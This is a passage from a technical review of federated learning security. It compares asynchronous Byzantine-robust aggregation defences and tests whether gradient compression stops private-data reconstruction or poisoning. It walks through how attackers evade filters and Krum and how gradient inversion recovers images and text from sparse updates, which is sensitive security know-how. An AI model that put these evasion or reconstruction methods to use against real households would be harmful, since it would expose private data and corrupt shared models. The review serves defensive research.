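Yang and Li tested BASGD with 30 devices and evenly distributed data. It trained well when three or six devices sent reversed gradients at ten times their normal length. Without an attack, accuracy was slightly lower than with plain asynchronous training and fell further as they added buffers. Sending momentum instead of plain gradients made BASGD more resistant to ALIE and similar attacks.

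Delay still affects the median when the server buffers updates. In the one-weight example, suppose three honest devices started at $w = 2$, $w = 1$ and $w = -0.5$. Their updates are 2, 1 and −0.5, and the median is 1, although the correct gradient is now −0.5. The spread between honest updates also makes malicious ones harder to distinguish, just as uneven data does. The server can limit this spread by collecting only updates that started from the same model version, but then it cannot include very late ones.

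### Checks against clean data

A server with its own clean data can judge each update as it arrives, by comparing it with a reference update like the one in FLTrust. In Zeno++, the server computes a reference gradient $v$, rescales the device's gradient $g$ to the same length and accepts it if

$$\gamma \langle v, g \rangle - \rho \|g\|^2 \ge -\gamma \epsilon.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate, a larger $\rho$ makes the test stricter, and a larger $\epsilon$ makes it more lenient. Because the two gradients have the same length, the condition requires their cosine similarity to be at least $\rho/\gamma - \epsilon/\|v\|^2$. With the settings that Xie, Koyejo and Gupta used, this minimum is at most 0.02, so the test mainly rejects updates that point away from the reference. To save work, the server recomputes the reference only once every ten changes to the model.

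In a test on CIFAR-10 with ten devices and 2,500 clean images on the server, the model trained with Zeno++ kept improving even when eight devices sent reversed, enlarged gradients. It also did better than a model trained only on the server's images, but Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest updates.

AFLGuard uses a different test. The server accepts an update if its distance from the reference $g_s$ is less than a set multiple $c$ of the reference's length:

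$$\|g_i - g_s\| < c \, \|g_s\|.$$

With $c = 0.5$, AFLGuard accepts an update only if it is within 30 degrees of the reference and between half and one and a half times the reference's length. Fang and colleagues argue that Zeno++ is too strict with honest devices, because delays and differences in data can make an honest update point away from the reference. But AFLGuard accepts such an update only if $c$ is above 1, since any update at 90 degrees or more is at least one reference length away. A setting of 1.5 would also accept a reversed update almost half as long as the reference.

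Neither method requires the sender's identity or a limit on the number of malicious devices, so a home that returns after a month poses no special problem. But both need clean data that resembles the data in the homes.

### Checks against a device's own past

Without clean data, the server can compare a device's new update with its previous one. If the loss is smooth, a small change in the model should change an honest gradient only a little. Damaskinos and colleagues' method, Kardam, measures this with the ratio

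$$\lambda_i = \frac{\|g_i^{\text{new}} - g_i^{\text{old}}\|}{\|w^{\text{new}} - w^{\text{old}}\|},$$

where $w^{\text{new}}$ and $w^{\text{old}}$ are the model versions from which device $i$ computed the two updates. Suppose the model has moved by 2 and an honest device's update has changed by 1. The ratio is 0.5. If a device had sent honest updates of length 3 and suddenly reversed them, the change would be about 6 and the ratio about 3.

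Kardam assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ devices are malicious, and rejects updates whose ratio is in the top $f/n$. A second filter stops any $f$ devices from supplying more than $f$ of the last $2f + 1$ accepted updates. In the running example, no device can supply two of any 201 consecutive accepted updates, so a fast home still has to wait for other homes. Kardam then gives older updates less weight.

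Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio test will sometimes reject honest devices that are unusually fast or slow. But Xie, Koyejo and Gupta later reported that Kardam rejected nearly 99% of honest updates in their attack tests. Yang and Li found that it rejected 51% to 89% of honest updates, depending on the settings. It rejected almost exactly the same share of malicious updates, so in that test it worked no better than rejecting updates at random.

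### How SecureAFL fills in for absent devices

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, use the same ratio but no longer rely on it alone. The server processes each arrival in four steps:

1. It computes the device's ratio and adds it to a list of all the ratios so far.
2. It accepts the update if the ratio is no higher than the 80th percentile of the list.
3. It estimates what every other device would send if it trained on the current model.
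4. It takes the median of these estimates and the new update, or of the estimates alone if it rejected the update, and changes the model accordingly.

For an absent device $k$ that last reported on version $v$, the estimate is

$$\hat g_k = g_k^{\,v} + H_k \, (w_t - w_v).$$

The matrix $H_k$ describes how the device's gradient changes as the weights change. Computing it exactly would take too long, so the server uses L-BFGS, a standard method, to approximate its effect from the last three recorded changes. Suppose the model has one weight, and a device sent a gradient of 1.0 at $w = 2$. If the gradient changes by about 0.5 for each unit of $w$ and the model is now at $w = 1$, the estimated gradient is $1.0 + 0.5 \times (1 - 2) = 0.5$. SecureAFL tries to bring old vectors up to date in this way, whereas DeMoA gradually reduces their influence.

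The median matters because the filter misses some attacks. A device that has reversed its updates from the start has the same ratio as an honest one, since reversing both updates leaves the distance between them unchanged. An attacker who always sends the same harmful update has a ratio of zero.

Gao and colleagues tested SecureAFL against ten attacks, five untargeted and five backdoors. They used 50 devices for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ten for Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) and Udacity (steering angles for a self-driving car). The data was uneven, 20% of the devices were malicious, and updates were up to ten versions old. The seven comparison methods included Sageflow, which uses clean data, and AsyncDefender, which weights updates by their similarity to the shared model. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, with the highest success rate of any backdoor in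 the last column:

| Method | No attack | Random noise | Min-Max | Adaptive attack | Highest backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 80% | 84% | 86% | 100% |
| Kardam | 25% | 45% | 82% | 87% | 100% |
| BASGD | 29% | 81% | 88% | 89% | 100% |
| Sageflow | 28% | 83% | 85% | 81% | 100% |
| AsyncDefender | 26% | 49% | 55% | 66% | 44% |
| Zeno++ | 23% | 33% | 34% | 32% | 54% |
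| AFLGuard | 25% | 37% | 39% | 37% | 32% |
| SecureAFL | 23% | 30% | 32% | 35% | 10% |

In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows every device's update and how SecureAFL works, and tries to push the combined result as far as possible from what it would otherwise have been. SecureAFL did not always come first against it:

| Dataset | SecureAFL, no attack | SecureAFL, adaptive attack | Best other method, adaptive attack |
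|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 12% | 18% | 33% (Zeno++) |
| CIFAR-10 | 23% | 35% | 32% (Zeno++) |
| CIFAR-100 | 43% | 56% | 83% (Zeno++) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 58% | 62% | 60% (no defence) |
| Udacity (root mean squared error) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 (BASGD) |

On Tiny-ImageNet the attack barely affected the undefended model, so that result is weak evidence about any defence. Zeno++ and AFLGuard had only 100 clean examples, and on Fashion-MNIST their errors rose sharply as the data became more uneven. SecureAFL's errors stayed fairly steady, including when updates were up to 50 versions old.

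Gao and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. Under the adaptive attack on Fashion-MNIST, the error rose from 18% to 35% when a plain average replaced the median, and to 90% without either the filter or the estimates. When the server used only estimates and ignored every new update, the error was 41% even without an attack.

The estimates are crude. Early in training, their average error was 81% of the length of the true update, and it never fell below 59%. An estimate of zero would have an error of 100%. The median can apparently work with rough estimates, as long as enough real updates keep correcting them.

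In the simulations, the server picked devices at random, which made malicious updates easier to filter than they would be on a home network. The 20% of devices that were malicious sent about 20% of the updates. If fast attackers sent 40% of the updates, and their ratios were high, the 80th percentile would itself be a malicious device's ratio, and the filter would let many malicious updates through.

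### Devices with no history or a long gap

SecureAFL needs at least one earlier update from a device to compute its ratio or estimate its next update. Gao and colleagues limit the length of the first update in the training run, but give no rule for other devices' first updates. This hardly mattered in their Fashion-MNIST test, where each device reported about 400 times. In a home network, however, many devices may never report, as happened in Yang and colleagues' smartphone simulations. The server would have no estimates for those devices, so the median would leave them out.

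A server could store a new home's first update as history without using it to change the model. This would prevent an attacker from gaining immediate influence by registering new devices, but each new home would need a second turn before it could affect the model.

Long gaps create a different weakness because an attacker could behave honestly, wait and then attack. In the earlier example, a sudden reversal gave a ratio of 3 because the model had moved by only 2. If the device had sent nothing until the model had moved by 20, the same reversal would have given a ratio of 0.3, lower than the honest device's 0.5. The estimate for a device also becomes less reliable the further the model moves from the version the device last received.

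Very short gaps between reports can cause the server to reject honest updates. If the model has moved by only 0.1 between two reports, and the random choice of training examples changes the update by 0.5, the ratio of the update's change to the model's is 5, and the server would probably reject the update. The server could reduce both problems by comparing devices only with others that had similar gaps, but nobody seems to have tested this.

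For 1,000 homes and a model the size of Gboard's, storing three recorded changes per device would take about 17 gigabytes, which is manageable. The loss of privacy may matter more, because the server has a record of how each household's gradients change over time. Gao and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation if this is a concern, but a server that receives only sums could not compute the ratios or estimates.

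### Working partly in batches

In *FedHAN* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the server caches the latest update from each device and changes the model after every $K$ arrivals. It gives older updates less weight, and adds cached updates from absent devices if they point in roughly the same direction as the new ones. With a decay factor of 0.9 per version, an update three versions old keeps 73% of its weight, and one 20 versions old keeps 12%. Weak devices can train a smaller part of the model.

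To find attackers, the server measures the distance between each device's update and the overall update for the same model version, so that it does not flag updates just for being old. If the distances fall into separate groups, it removes the devices in the group with the larger distances. It then returns to a model from before the attack and repeats the training from there. It estimates most of the honest devices' updates from stored ones and occasionally asks those devices for fresh ones. This repairs damage done before the server noticed the attack, which the other methods here do not attempt.

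With 1,000 devices, 20 updates per batch and no attack, FedHAN reached up to 98.9% accuracy on digits and 47.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.4% and 41.4% for the better of two other asynchronous methods. The detection tests used only 50 devices, ten of them malicious. FedHAN correctly classified every device under one untargeted attack, 87% to 91% of them under a backdoor attack and 82% to 90% when attackers flipped labels.

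For flipped labels on CIFAR-10, the results table gives a false-alarm rate of 31%, or about 12 of the 40 honest devices. The rate could instead be 14%, or about six devices, because the paper's text swaps the two types of error when it describes the digit results. Either rate would be a serious drawback in a home network, especially if each false alarm also triggered a rollback.

*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (Cox, Mălan and colleagues, 2024) adapts FLAME's grouping of similar updates to late arrivals. Its method, Catalyst, needs no clean data and does not wait for the slowest devices, though Gao and colleagues count it as partly asynchronous because the server still collects a batch. The attack by Mouri and colleagues broke the original FLAME, so Catalyst would need testing against that attack.

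### Wait, discard, buffer or accept

Waiting for every device is simple and allows the median to be taken over a full set of updates, but a single unplugged camera can stall the round. A deadline prevents this, and it can be long. On the slowest line, a device might take 16 seconds to download a 20-megabyte model, 120 seconds to train and 160 seconds to upload, which would just meet a five-minute deadline. A thousand such rounds would take about three and a half days, compared with roughly one and a half to two days at Gboard's pace. That would be acceptable for many home models.

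Discarding late updates is quicker, but it excludes the slow homes that often have the most data, and favours attackers with fast connections.

Accepting each update as it arrives makes sense when devices' speeds differ too much for any reasonable deadline. If representative clean data is available, Zeno++ or AFLGuard would be the simpler choice, because homes with long gaps between updates need no special treatment. SecureAFL has better results on uneven data, but it handles new and rarely seen devices poorly, which is a serious weakness in a home network.

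For the 1,000 homes in the running example, a long deadline combined with a buffer looks like the safest option. An update that missed one deadline could join the next round, only one version old, and the server would count at most one update per device. The server would then take the median of updates from nearly the same model, and slow homes would still influence the result. The tests above and Maric and Abbas's buffer for thin rounds support the separate parts of this design, but the combination still needs testing with real home delays and an attacker who deliberately reports late.

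## Whether sending fewer numbers protects private data

A device on a slow uplink can finish sooner by leaving out most of its update or rounding the numbers coarsely, and the shared model often learns almost as well. This compression stops the earliest attacks that reconstruct private data from updates, but later attacks have recovered data from updates with 90% to 99% of the entries missing.

### Ways to shrink an update

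With top-k sparsification, the device sends only the $k$ entries of its update with the largest absolute values, along with their positions, and the server treats the rest as zero. For example, if the update is (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.6, 0.2) and $k = 2$, the device sends 0.9 for position 1 and −0.6 for position 4.

With random sparsification, the device picks at random which entries of the update to send. It usually scales up those entries so that the result equals the full update on average. If the device and the server generate the entries' positions from the same random seed, the device doesn't need to send the positions.

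Quantization keeps every entry but stores it in fewer bits than the usual 32. An 8-bit version allows 256 values, and the most extreme version, signSGD, sends only each entry's plus or minus sign.

Error feedback corrects for what compression leaves out. The device stores the missing part and adds it to its next update. If $C$ is the compression method, $\Delta_t$ the update from the device's turn $t$ and $e_t$ the stored remainder, the device sends $c_t$ and keeps $e_{t+1}$:

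$$c_t = C(\Delta_t + e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = \Delta_t + e_t - c_t.$$

In the example, the device stores the remainder (0, −0.1, 0.05, 0, 0.2). If its next update is (0.1, −0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.15), the total is (0.1, −0.4, 0.15, 0.2, 0.35), and it sends −0.4 and 0.35. Without the remainder, it would have sent −0.3 and 0.2.

The savings are large on a thin uplink. For a model with 1.4 million weights, like Gboard's, and a line that uploads 1 Mbit/s:

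| Method | Size | Upload time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete update | 5.6 MB | 45 s |
| 8-bit quantization | 1.4 MB | 11 s |
| Top 10% of entries | 1.1 MB | 9 s |
| Signs only | 0.18 MB | 1.4 s |
| Top 1% of entries | 0.11 MB | 0.9 s |
| Random 1% with a shared seed | 0.06 MB | 0.4 s |

In the top-k figures, each entry sent takes four bytes for its value and four for its position, so top-k saves nothing if the device sends half of its entries. The device still has to download the complete model.

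### Evidence that compression blocks reconstruction

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, tested compression against their own gradient-matching attack by setting between 1% and 70% of the gradient entries to zero, starting with the smallest. Removing up to 10% had almost no effect on the attack. At 20% the recovered pictures had obvious flaws, and beyond that they were unrecognisable. Other researchers had already used error feedback to train models with more than 99% of entries removed, so Zhu and colleagues recommended compression as a practical defence.

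The paper's results for quantization were less encouraging. Storing gradient entries in 16 bits did not stop the attack. Storing them in 8 bits did, but it cut accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 76% to 54%. The attack was also weak by later standards, since it worked only on batches of up to eight images and at resolutions up to 64×64 pixels.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning*, argued on theoretical grounds that compressing gradients prevents an attacker from fully recovering an image. They studied top-k and PowerSGD, which replaces each table of gradients with the product of two much thinner tables. Compression changes the direction of the gradient that the attacker tries to match, so even the true image no longer matches perfectly.

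They tested the argument on ResNet-18 with the 2020 version of gradient matching. They scored similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones:

| Update sent | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Top-k, lightest compression tested | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| PowerSGD, lightest compression tested | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

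With the heaviest top-k compression, every score was below 0.01. But each score is an average over only ten images, and the attack did not account for the compression.

Compression made little difference to membership inference in most of these tests. In this attack, an attacker guesses whether a particular example was in the training data, here from the trained model's predictions and losses. A model trained with compressed updates can still memorize its training examples.

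### What top-k leaves intact

Top-k does not change the gradient entries it keeps. If the model starts with a linear layer, an attacker can therefore still divide weight gradients by bias gradients to recover every pixel whose entry top-k keeps.

Suppose a picture has four pixels, (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.6), and the error at a neuron is 0.5. The weight gradient is (0.45, 0.40, 0.05, 0.30) and the bias gradient is 0.5. With $k = 3$, the device sends the three largest entries, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.40. The server can divide 0.45 and 0.40 by the bias gradient to recover the first two pixels exactly. No missing entry is larger than 0.40, so the other two pixels are at most 0.8.

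If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no weight entry can be larger in magnitude than the bias entry of the same neuron. Top-k therefore keeps the bias entry needed for the division whenever it keeps any of that neuron's weight entries. Random sparsification that keeps 1% of entries would keep the bias entry of only about one neuron in 100.

This simple division needs a neuron that only one picture activates. The attacks that separate large batches may be more fragile. SPEAR depends on the complete gradient table having low rank, which scattered zeros usually destroy. The attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi subtracts each recovered picture's whole contribution before looking for the next, which is difficult if much of the picture is missing. Sparsification might well stop both attacks, but this needs testing because they succeeded on complete updates.

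Gradients also contain a lot of repeated information. In *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) used formulas to reconstruct inputs from the gradients of convolutional layers. For certain layers, they needed fewer than 5% of the constraints that researchers had thought necessary. This result is a reason to doubt that removing 95% of a gradient's entries removes 95% of its information, although they did not obtain it by sparsifying updates.

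### Reconstruction from 10%, 5% and 1% of an update

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, repeated the pruning test with the 2020 attack. They used ResNet-18 and 50 CIFAR-10 images, and gave the attacker the labels and the batch's normalisation statistics. They measured the difference between the recovered and original pictures with LPIPS, a score based on how a neural network perceives images. Lower scores mean a closer match:

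| Entries removed | Model accuracy | LPIPS, one image | LPIPS, batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 93.0% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 88.6% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The reconstructed pictures were still recognisable after 90% of the gradient's entries were removed. Huang and colleagues concluded that removing 99.9% might be safe, but this lowered the model's accuracy by about ten percentage points. Increasing the batch from one image to 16 hindered the attack more than removing 90% of the entries did. Removing entries also didn't slow the attack, which took about a quarter of an hour per batch on one graphics card.

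Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, made the search itself easier. Their attack works as follows:

1. Shrink the guessed image to a quarter of its width and height, so that there are 16 times fewer numbers to find.
2. Enlarge the guess again, run it through the model and compare its gradient with the update.
3. Adjust the small version to improve the match, and repeat.
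4. Sharpen the result with a neural network trained on public photographs.

Each device trained for five local epochs on 16 photographs of 128×128 pixels, which together contain about 786,000 pixel values that an attacker must recover. For ResNet-18, one of the classifiers attacked, 5% of the update is roughly 550,000 numbers, fewer than the unknown pixel values. Shrinking the photographs reduces the unknowns to 49,000.

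With complete updates, the two additions together improved LPIPS from 0.7 to 0.2. The attack also produced pictures that looked similar to the originals whether top-k had removed 95% of the entries or quantization had reduced each entry to three bits. When only the signs of the entries were sent, the pictures still showed the main objects, but with less contrast. Yue and colleagues judged these compressed results mainly by eye. They also assumed that the attacker knew the labels, and they used a sharpening network trained on the same kind of photographs as those under attack.

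In *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the server takes images similar to the private ones, computes their gradients at the current model and compresses those gradients as a device would. It then trains a second network to turn compressed gradients back into images.

One test of the attack used CIFAR-10 images with 99% of the gradient entries removed. On LeNet, a small classifier with 15,000 weights, that leaves about 150 numbers from which to recover 3,072 pixel values. The mean squared pixel error for a single image was 0.029, compared with 0.138 and 0.043 for two older attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniform picture of average colour would have an error of about 0.06, so the attack recovered only a rough likeness. When the attack used only the signs of the gradient entries, its error was 0.014.

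The attack needs examples similar to the private data. Five thousand similar images worked nearly as well as 50,000. When the attack had only artificial images and images from other classes, the error at 99% pruning was 0.045, no better than the stronger of the older attacks. A camera company would have plenty of suitable pictures, but it would probably have to retrain the second network as the shared model changed. In the image tests, training that network took about an hour and a half on one graphics card.

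Compressed gradients leaked text too. Wu and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify sentences. Their attack recovered 59% of the tokens in a single sentence after 99% pruning, compared with 62% from the complete gradient. An older attack recovered 6%. On a smaller model that predicted the next word, the older attack recovered 74% of tokens from complete gradients and 100% from their signs alone. Wu and colleagues attribute this to chance, because matching signs happened to suit that model, but the result shows that compression can help an attacker.

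These results are from 2021 and 2022, on image classifiers and text models much smaller than current ones.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *CENSOR*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran five attacks against top-k sparsification on three image datasets. Each device sent the gradient of a single image on a newly initialised ResNet-18, which is the easiest case for an attacker. In 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and dataset, the recovered images were on average more similar to the originals with sparsification than without it. The best attack on CIFAR-10 scored an SSIM of 0.96 with sparsification, compared with 0.93 for complete updates. Each test used only ten images, so small differences mean little, but sparsification gave no dependable protection in these tests.

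Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, used batches of 16, three simulated devices and one local step. They removed 90% of the entries and compared older attacks with newer ones that use image-generating networks. These are the SSIM scores before and after pruning:

| Dataset | 2020 gradient matching | DGGI | CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
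| CIFAR-10 | 0.47 → 0.04 | 0.50 → 0.16 | 0.99 → 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.33 → 0.03 | 0.76 → 0.12 | 0.95 → 0.36 |
| ImageNet | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.65 → 0.11 |

Pruning stopped the 2020 attack on all three datasets, but CI-Net still recovered close likenesses of the small photographs. It did much worse on X-rays and ImageNet. Pruning cut the model's accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 points on X-rays. Removing 99% of entries weakened CI-Net further. On CIFAR-10, its score on another similarity measure, FSIM, fell from 0.91 at 90% pruning to 0.66 at 99%.

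Ren and Zhang used sigmoid activations, which make reconstruction easier. Their tests show that sparsification is unreliable protection when the complete updates would already leak private data. The tests are not evidence that most home cameras would leak, because gradient matching fails on most modern image networks even with complete updates.

*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious server changes the model's weights but not its architecture. The attack first recovers the signals entering a linear layer deep in the network. It then searches for the simplest image that could have produced them, since natural images can be described with few numbers. Gong and colleagues report that the attack remains effective against both sparsification and quantization.

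### Why the results conflict

An attack that ignores the compression can fail, as the five-entry update from earlier shows. The true image has the gradient (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.6, 0.2), but the server receives (0.9, 0, 0, −0.6, 0). Suppose a wrong image has the gradient (0.85, 0, 0, −0.65, 0). Its squared distance from the received update is 0.005, compared with 0.0525 for the true image's gradient, so the attack selects the wrong image.

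If the attacker applies top-k to each guess before comparing, the distance for the true image falls to zero, while the distance for the wrong image stays at 0.005. Li and colleagues' argument that no guess can match perfectly therefore applies only to an attacker who skips this step. The server can easily apply top-k because it normally specifies the compression method. If it didn't know $k$, it could count the non-zero entries, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

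Knowing what images look like also helps an attacker. Yue and colleagues' attack succeeded even though it compared complete gradients with top-k updates, probably because few realistic images produce a misleading match. Wu and colleagues' network learned about both the compression and the images from its training examples.

This knowledge can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Zhang and colleagues ran GGL, a generator-based attack, on the gradients of six different bird photographs. It produced six sharp bird pictures that resembled each other more than the originals, because it had inferred the label and generated a typical bird. The result still reveals that the household photographed a bird, but it doesn't reveal the photograph itself. The fewer entries a device sends, the more an attacker has to fill in this way.

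### Error feedback over many rounds

Error feedback delays information rather than destroying it. If the remainder starts at zero, adding up everything a device sends over $T$ turns gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t - e_{T+1}.$$

The server eventually receives the sum of all the complete updates, except for the last remainder. If a device sends 1% of its entries each turn, it needs at least 100 turns to send every entry once. In the running example, a home gets about 50 turns in 1,000 rounds, so the server would see at most half of the entries. If the device sends 10% each turn, ten turns could be enough, which would take about 200 rounds.

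It is unclear how much this helps an attacker. The sum mixes gradients from different batches and different versions of the model, which should make gradient matching harder. But a camera that trains on the same 40 pictures every time sends related updates, and entries missing from one may appear in the next. The first update contains no remainder, and it may come early in training, when Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks work best. Testing reconstruction directly on a series of such updates would settle the question.

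The remainder can also outlast the data. If a family deletes a photograph after the device has trained on it, the stored remainder still contains part of the photograph's gradient, and the device may upload that part months later. Clearing the remainder whenever someone deletes data would prevent this but slightly reduce accuracy.

If an upload fails or the server rejects it as late, the device has to put its entries back into the remainder, or they are lost. The device therefore needs confirmation that the server used the update.

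### What the chosen positions reveal

With top-k, the positions depend on the data, so they can reveal private information even without the values. A language model's embedding table has a row for each token, and Zhu and colleagues note that it produces gradients only for words that occur in the training text. If a keyboard sends any entry from the row for "insulin", the server learns that someone in the household typed the word. A complete update reveals this too. Top-k hides the words whose entries are too small to send, but error feedback may reveal them later.

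The gradient of a classifier's final layer can reveal the label. For a single example, the gradient of each output's bias is the predicted probability of that class, minus one if the class is correct. Suppose a camera model gives probabilities of 0.5 for a person, 0.3 for a parcel and 0.2 for a pet, and the picture shows a pet. The gradients are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. The correct class has the only negative entry, and its size equals the sum of the others. Top-k, which sends only the k largest entries by absolute value, is therefore most likely to keep the entry that reveals the label. A larger batch combines the gradients of several examples, which makes the labels harder to recover.

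Choosing positions at random from a shared seed avoids this problem because the choice does not depend on the data. However, it often discards the largest entries, so training usually needs more rounds or a larger share of the update.

### Lost packets and broken uploads

A bad Wi-Fi link does not protect private data the way deliberate sparsification does, because TCP resends missing packets. The upload takes longer but is no more private.

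A system that used UDP without resending lost packets would lose some entries permanently, but usually too few to matter. A 5.6-megabyte update fills about 4,000 packets of 1,400 bytes. At the 0.3% loss that Gul measured in Liverpool, about 12 packets would be lost, and with them 4,200 of the 1.4 million entries. If the packets are numbered, the server can identify the missing entries and leave them out of the comparison.

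An upload that breaks off halfway can be worse for the household than one that never starts, because a curious server can read the part that arrived even if it discards the update for training. It can also read a complete update that it rejects for arriving after the deadline. If the device then adds the rejected update to its remainder, it will send much of the same information again in a later round.

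## How sparse updates change the defence against poisoning

Sparsification can help or hinder an attacker, depending largely on whether the server or each device picks which entries of an update to keep. If the server combines complete updates and applies only a few entries of the result, malicious devices can do less damage. If each device picks its own entries to save bandwidth, malicious devices can concentrate on entries that few honest devices send.

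### When the server picks the entries

Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, proposed an early defence of the first kind:

1. Each device's update is complete, and norm clipping limits its length.
2. The server averages the updates and adds the average to a stored remainder.
3. The server applies the $k$ largest entries of this total to the model and stores the rest as the new remainder.

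An attacker whose goal differs from the honest majority's usually needs to change different weights, and those entries rarely reach the top $k$. Suppose five of 50 devices are malicious, and each puts its whole clipped length of 1 on the same entry, which honest devices leave alone, so that entry averages 0.1. If the honest devices push two other entries by 0.4 and 0.3, and $k = 2$, the server applies those two and holds back the attackers' entry.

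The remainder weakens this protection because it also stores the attackers' contribution. If they repeat the push, the stored value reaches 0.4 in the fourth round and enters the model, so the protection delays them but may not stop them.

Panda and colleagues argue that sparsity also stops damage from spreading. A poisoned weight changes the honest devices' next gradients, which change further weights. They prove an upper limit on the distance between the poisoned model and a clean one:

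$$R = \Lambda\,(1 + 2kc)^{\Lambda}\,(\rho + 2\gamma).$$

$\Lambda$ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, $c$ measures how strongly gradients react to changes in the weights, $\rho$ caps the attacker's push per round, and $\gamma$ caps the error from holding entries back. Without sparsification, $2k$ becomes the total number of weights and $\gamma$ is zero. The limit is far too loose to guarantee anything in practice. With the paper's training schedule, $k = 1{,}000$ and the value of $c$ for a one-layer network, the factor $(1 + 2kc)^{\Lambda}$ alone has about 650 digits.

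The tests were more informative. In most of them, Panda and colleagues simulated 10,000 devices, 2% of them malicious, with 100 per round. Each device had five pictures from a single class. The attackers all sent the same update, designed to make the model mislabel 500 chosen pictures. For FEMNIST (handwritten characters), they used 35,000 devices and tried to turn 7s into 1s. These are the attack's success rates:

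| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 81% | 100% | Training failed |
| Bulyan (repeated Krum, then a trimmed mean) | 36% | 82% | 100% | Training failed |
| SparseFed | 5% | 23% | 2% | 3% |

Every defence in the table included clipping. SparseFed failed without it, because an attacker could enlarge an update until its entries filled the top $k$. Knowing in advance which entries the server would apply barely helped an attacker.

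Sparse updates reduced accuracy by more than the 1% maximum stated in the paper's text. Without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90% to 87% with 50,000 entries per round, 83% with 5,000 and 80% with 1,000. The paper gives both 5,000 and 1,000 entries as its setting for the attack tests.

SparseFed also did badly in a later comparison with more attackers. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, made 25% of devices malicious and ran eight untargeted attacks. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.7% with SparseFed and 53.1% with plain averaging of the updates. SparseFed depends heavily on its clipping limit, which was probably too loose in this test, since even huge random updates did the same damage under both methods.

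In SparseFed, devices send complete updates, so the method does not make uploads smaller. Panda and colleagues also tested a version in which each device sends a compressed sketch of its update, and the server uses these sketches to estimate the largest entries of the summed updates.

### When each device picks its own entries

With ordinary top-k sparsification, each device sends the largest entries in its own update. Suppose five of the 50 reporting devices are malicious, and only three honest devices send a particular entry. If all five malicious devices send it too, they supply five of the eight contributions, or 62.5%, although they are 10% of the devices.

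Suppose only eight of 50 devices send a value for one entry of the update. Three are honest and send +1, and five are malicious and send −1. Averaging over the eight contributors gives −0.25. Averaging over all 50 devices, with zeros for the missing values, gives −0.04, which is smaller but still has the wrong sign. The median of the eight values is −1. The median of all 50 is 0 because 42 of them are zeros, so the corresponding weight would not move even without an attack.

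The fewer entries each device sends, the easier this becomes. If the 45 honest devices chose entries at random, the odds for any one entry would be:

| Share of entries sent | Average number of honest senders | Chance that five attackers outnumber them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5 | 5 in a billion |
| 10% | 4.5 | 53% |
| 1% | 0.45 | 99.99% |

Real devices send their largest entries rather than a random selection. These entries partly coincide across devices, so some are sent by many devices and others by few or none. An attacker can find the rarely sent entries by comparing successive shared models, because a weight does not change when no device sends an update for it. Many of these weights may hardly matter to a typical home, but some may matter for rare classes, such as dogs in the doorbell-camera example.

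Norm clipping does not prevent a malicious device from concentrating its update on a few entries. An honest update of length 1 spread evenly over 14,000 entries has values of about 0.008. A malicious device can spread the same length over only 100 entries, giving each a value of 0.1, about 12 times as large.

### Why Krum falters on sparse updates

Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours, which works only if honest updates are close together. If two honest updates of length 1 have no nonzero positions in common, their squared distance is $1 + 1 = 2$, however well both would improve the model. If an attacker reverses the sign of the first update, its squared distance from the second is still 2, so Krum cannot use that distance to tell the honest update from its opposite.

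When updates are sparse, attackers can get Krum to adopt a malicious update by sending identical copies of it. Suppose all 45 honest updates in a round have length 1 and share no positions, and five malicious devices send the same update of length 1 at other positions. With $f = 5$, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 43 nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the lowest score. Each honest update scores $43 \times 2 = 86$. Each malicious one has four neighbours at distance zero and scores $39 \times 2 = 78$, so Krum adopts the malicious update. Panda and colleagues saw the same weakness with complete updates when the honest devices' data differed greatly.

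### How SafeSparse checks positions and signs

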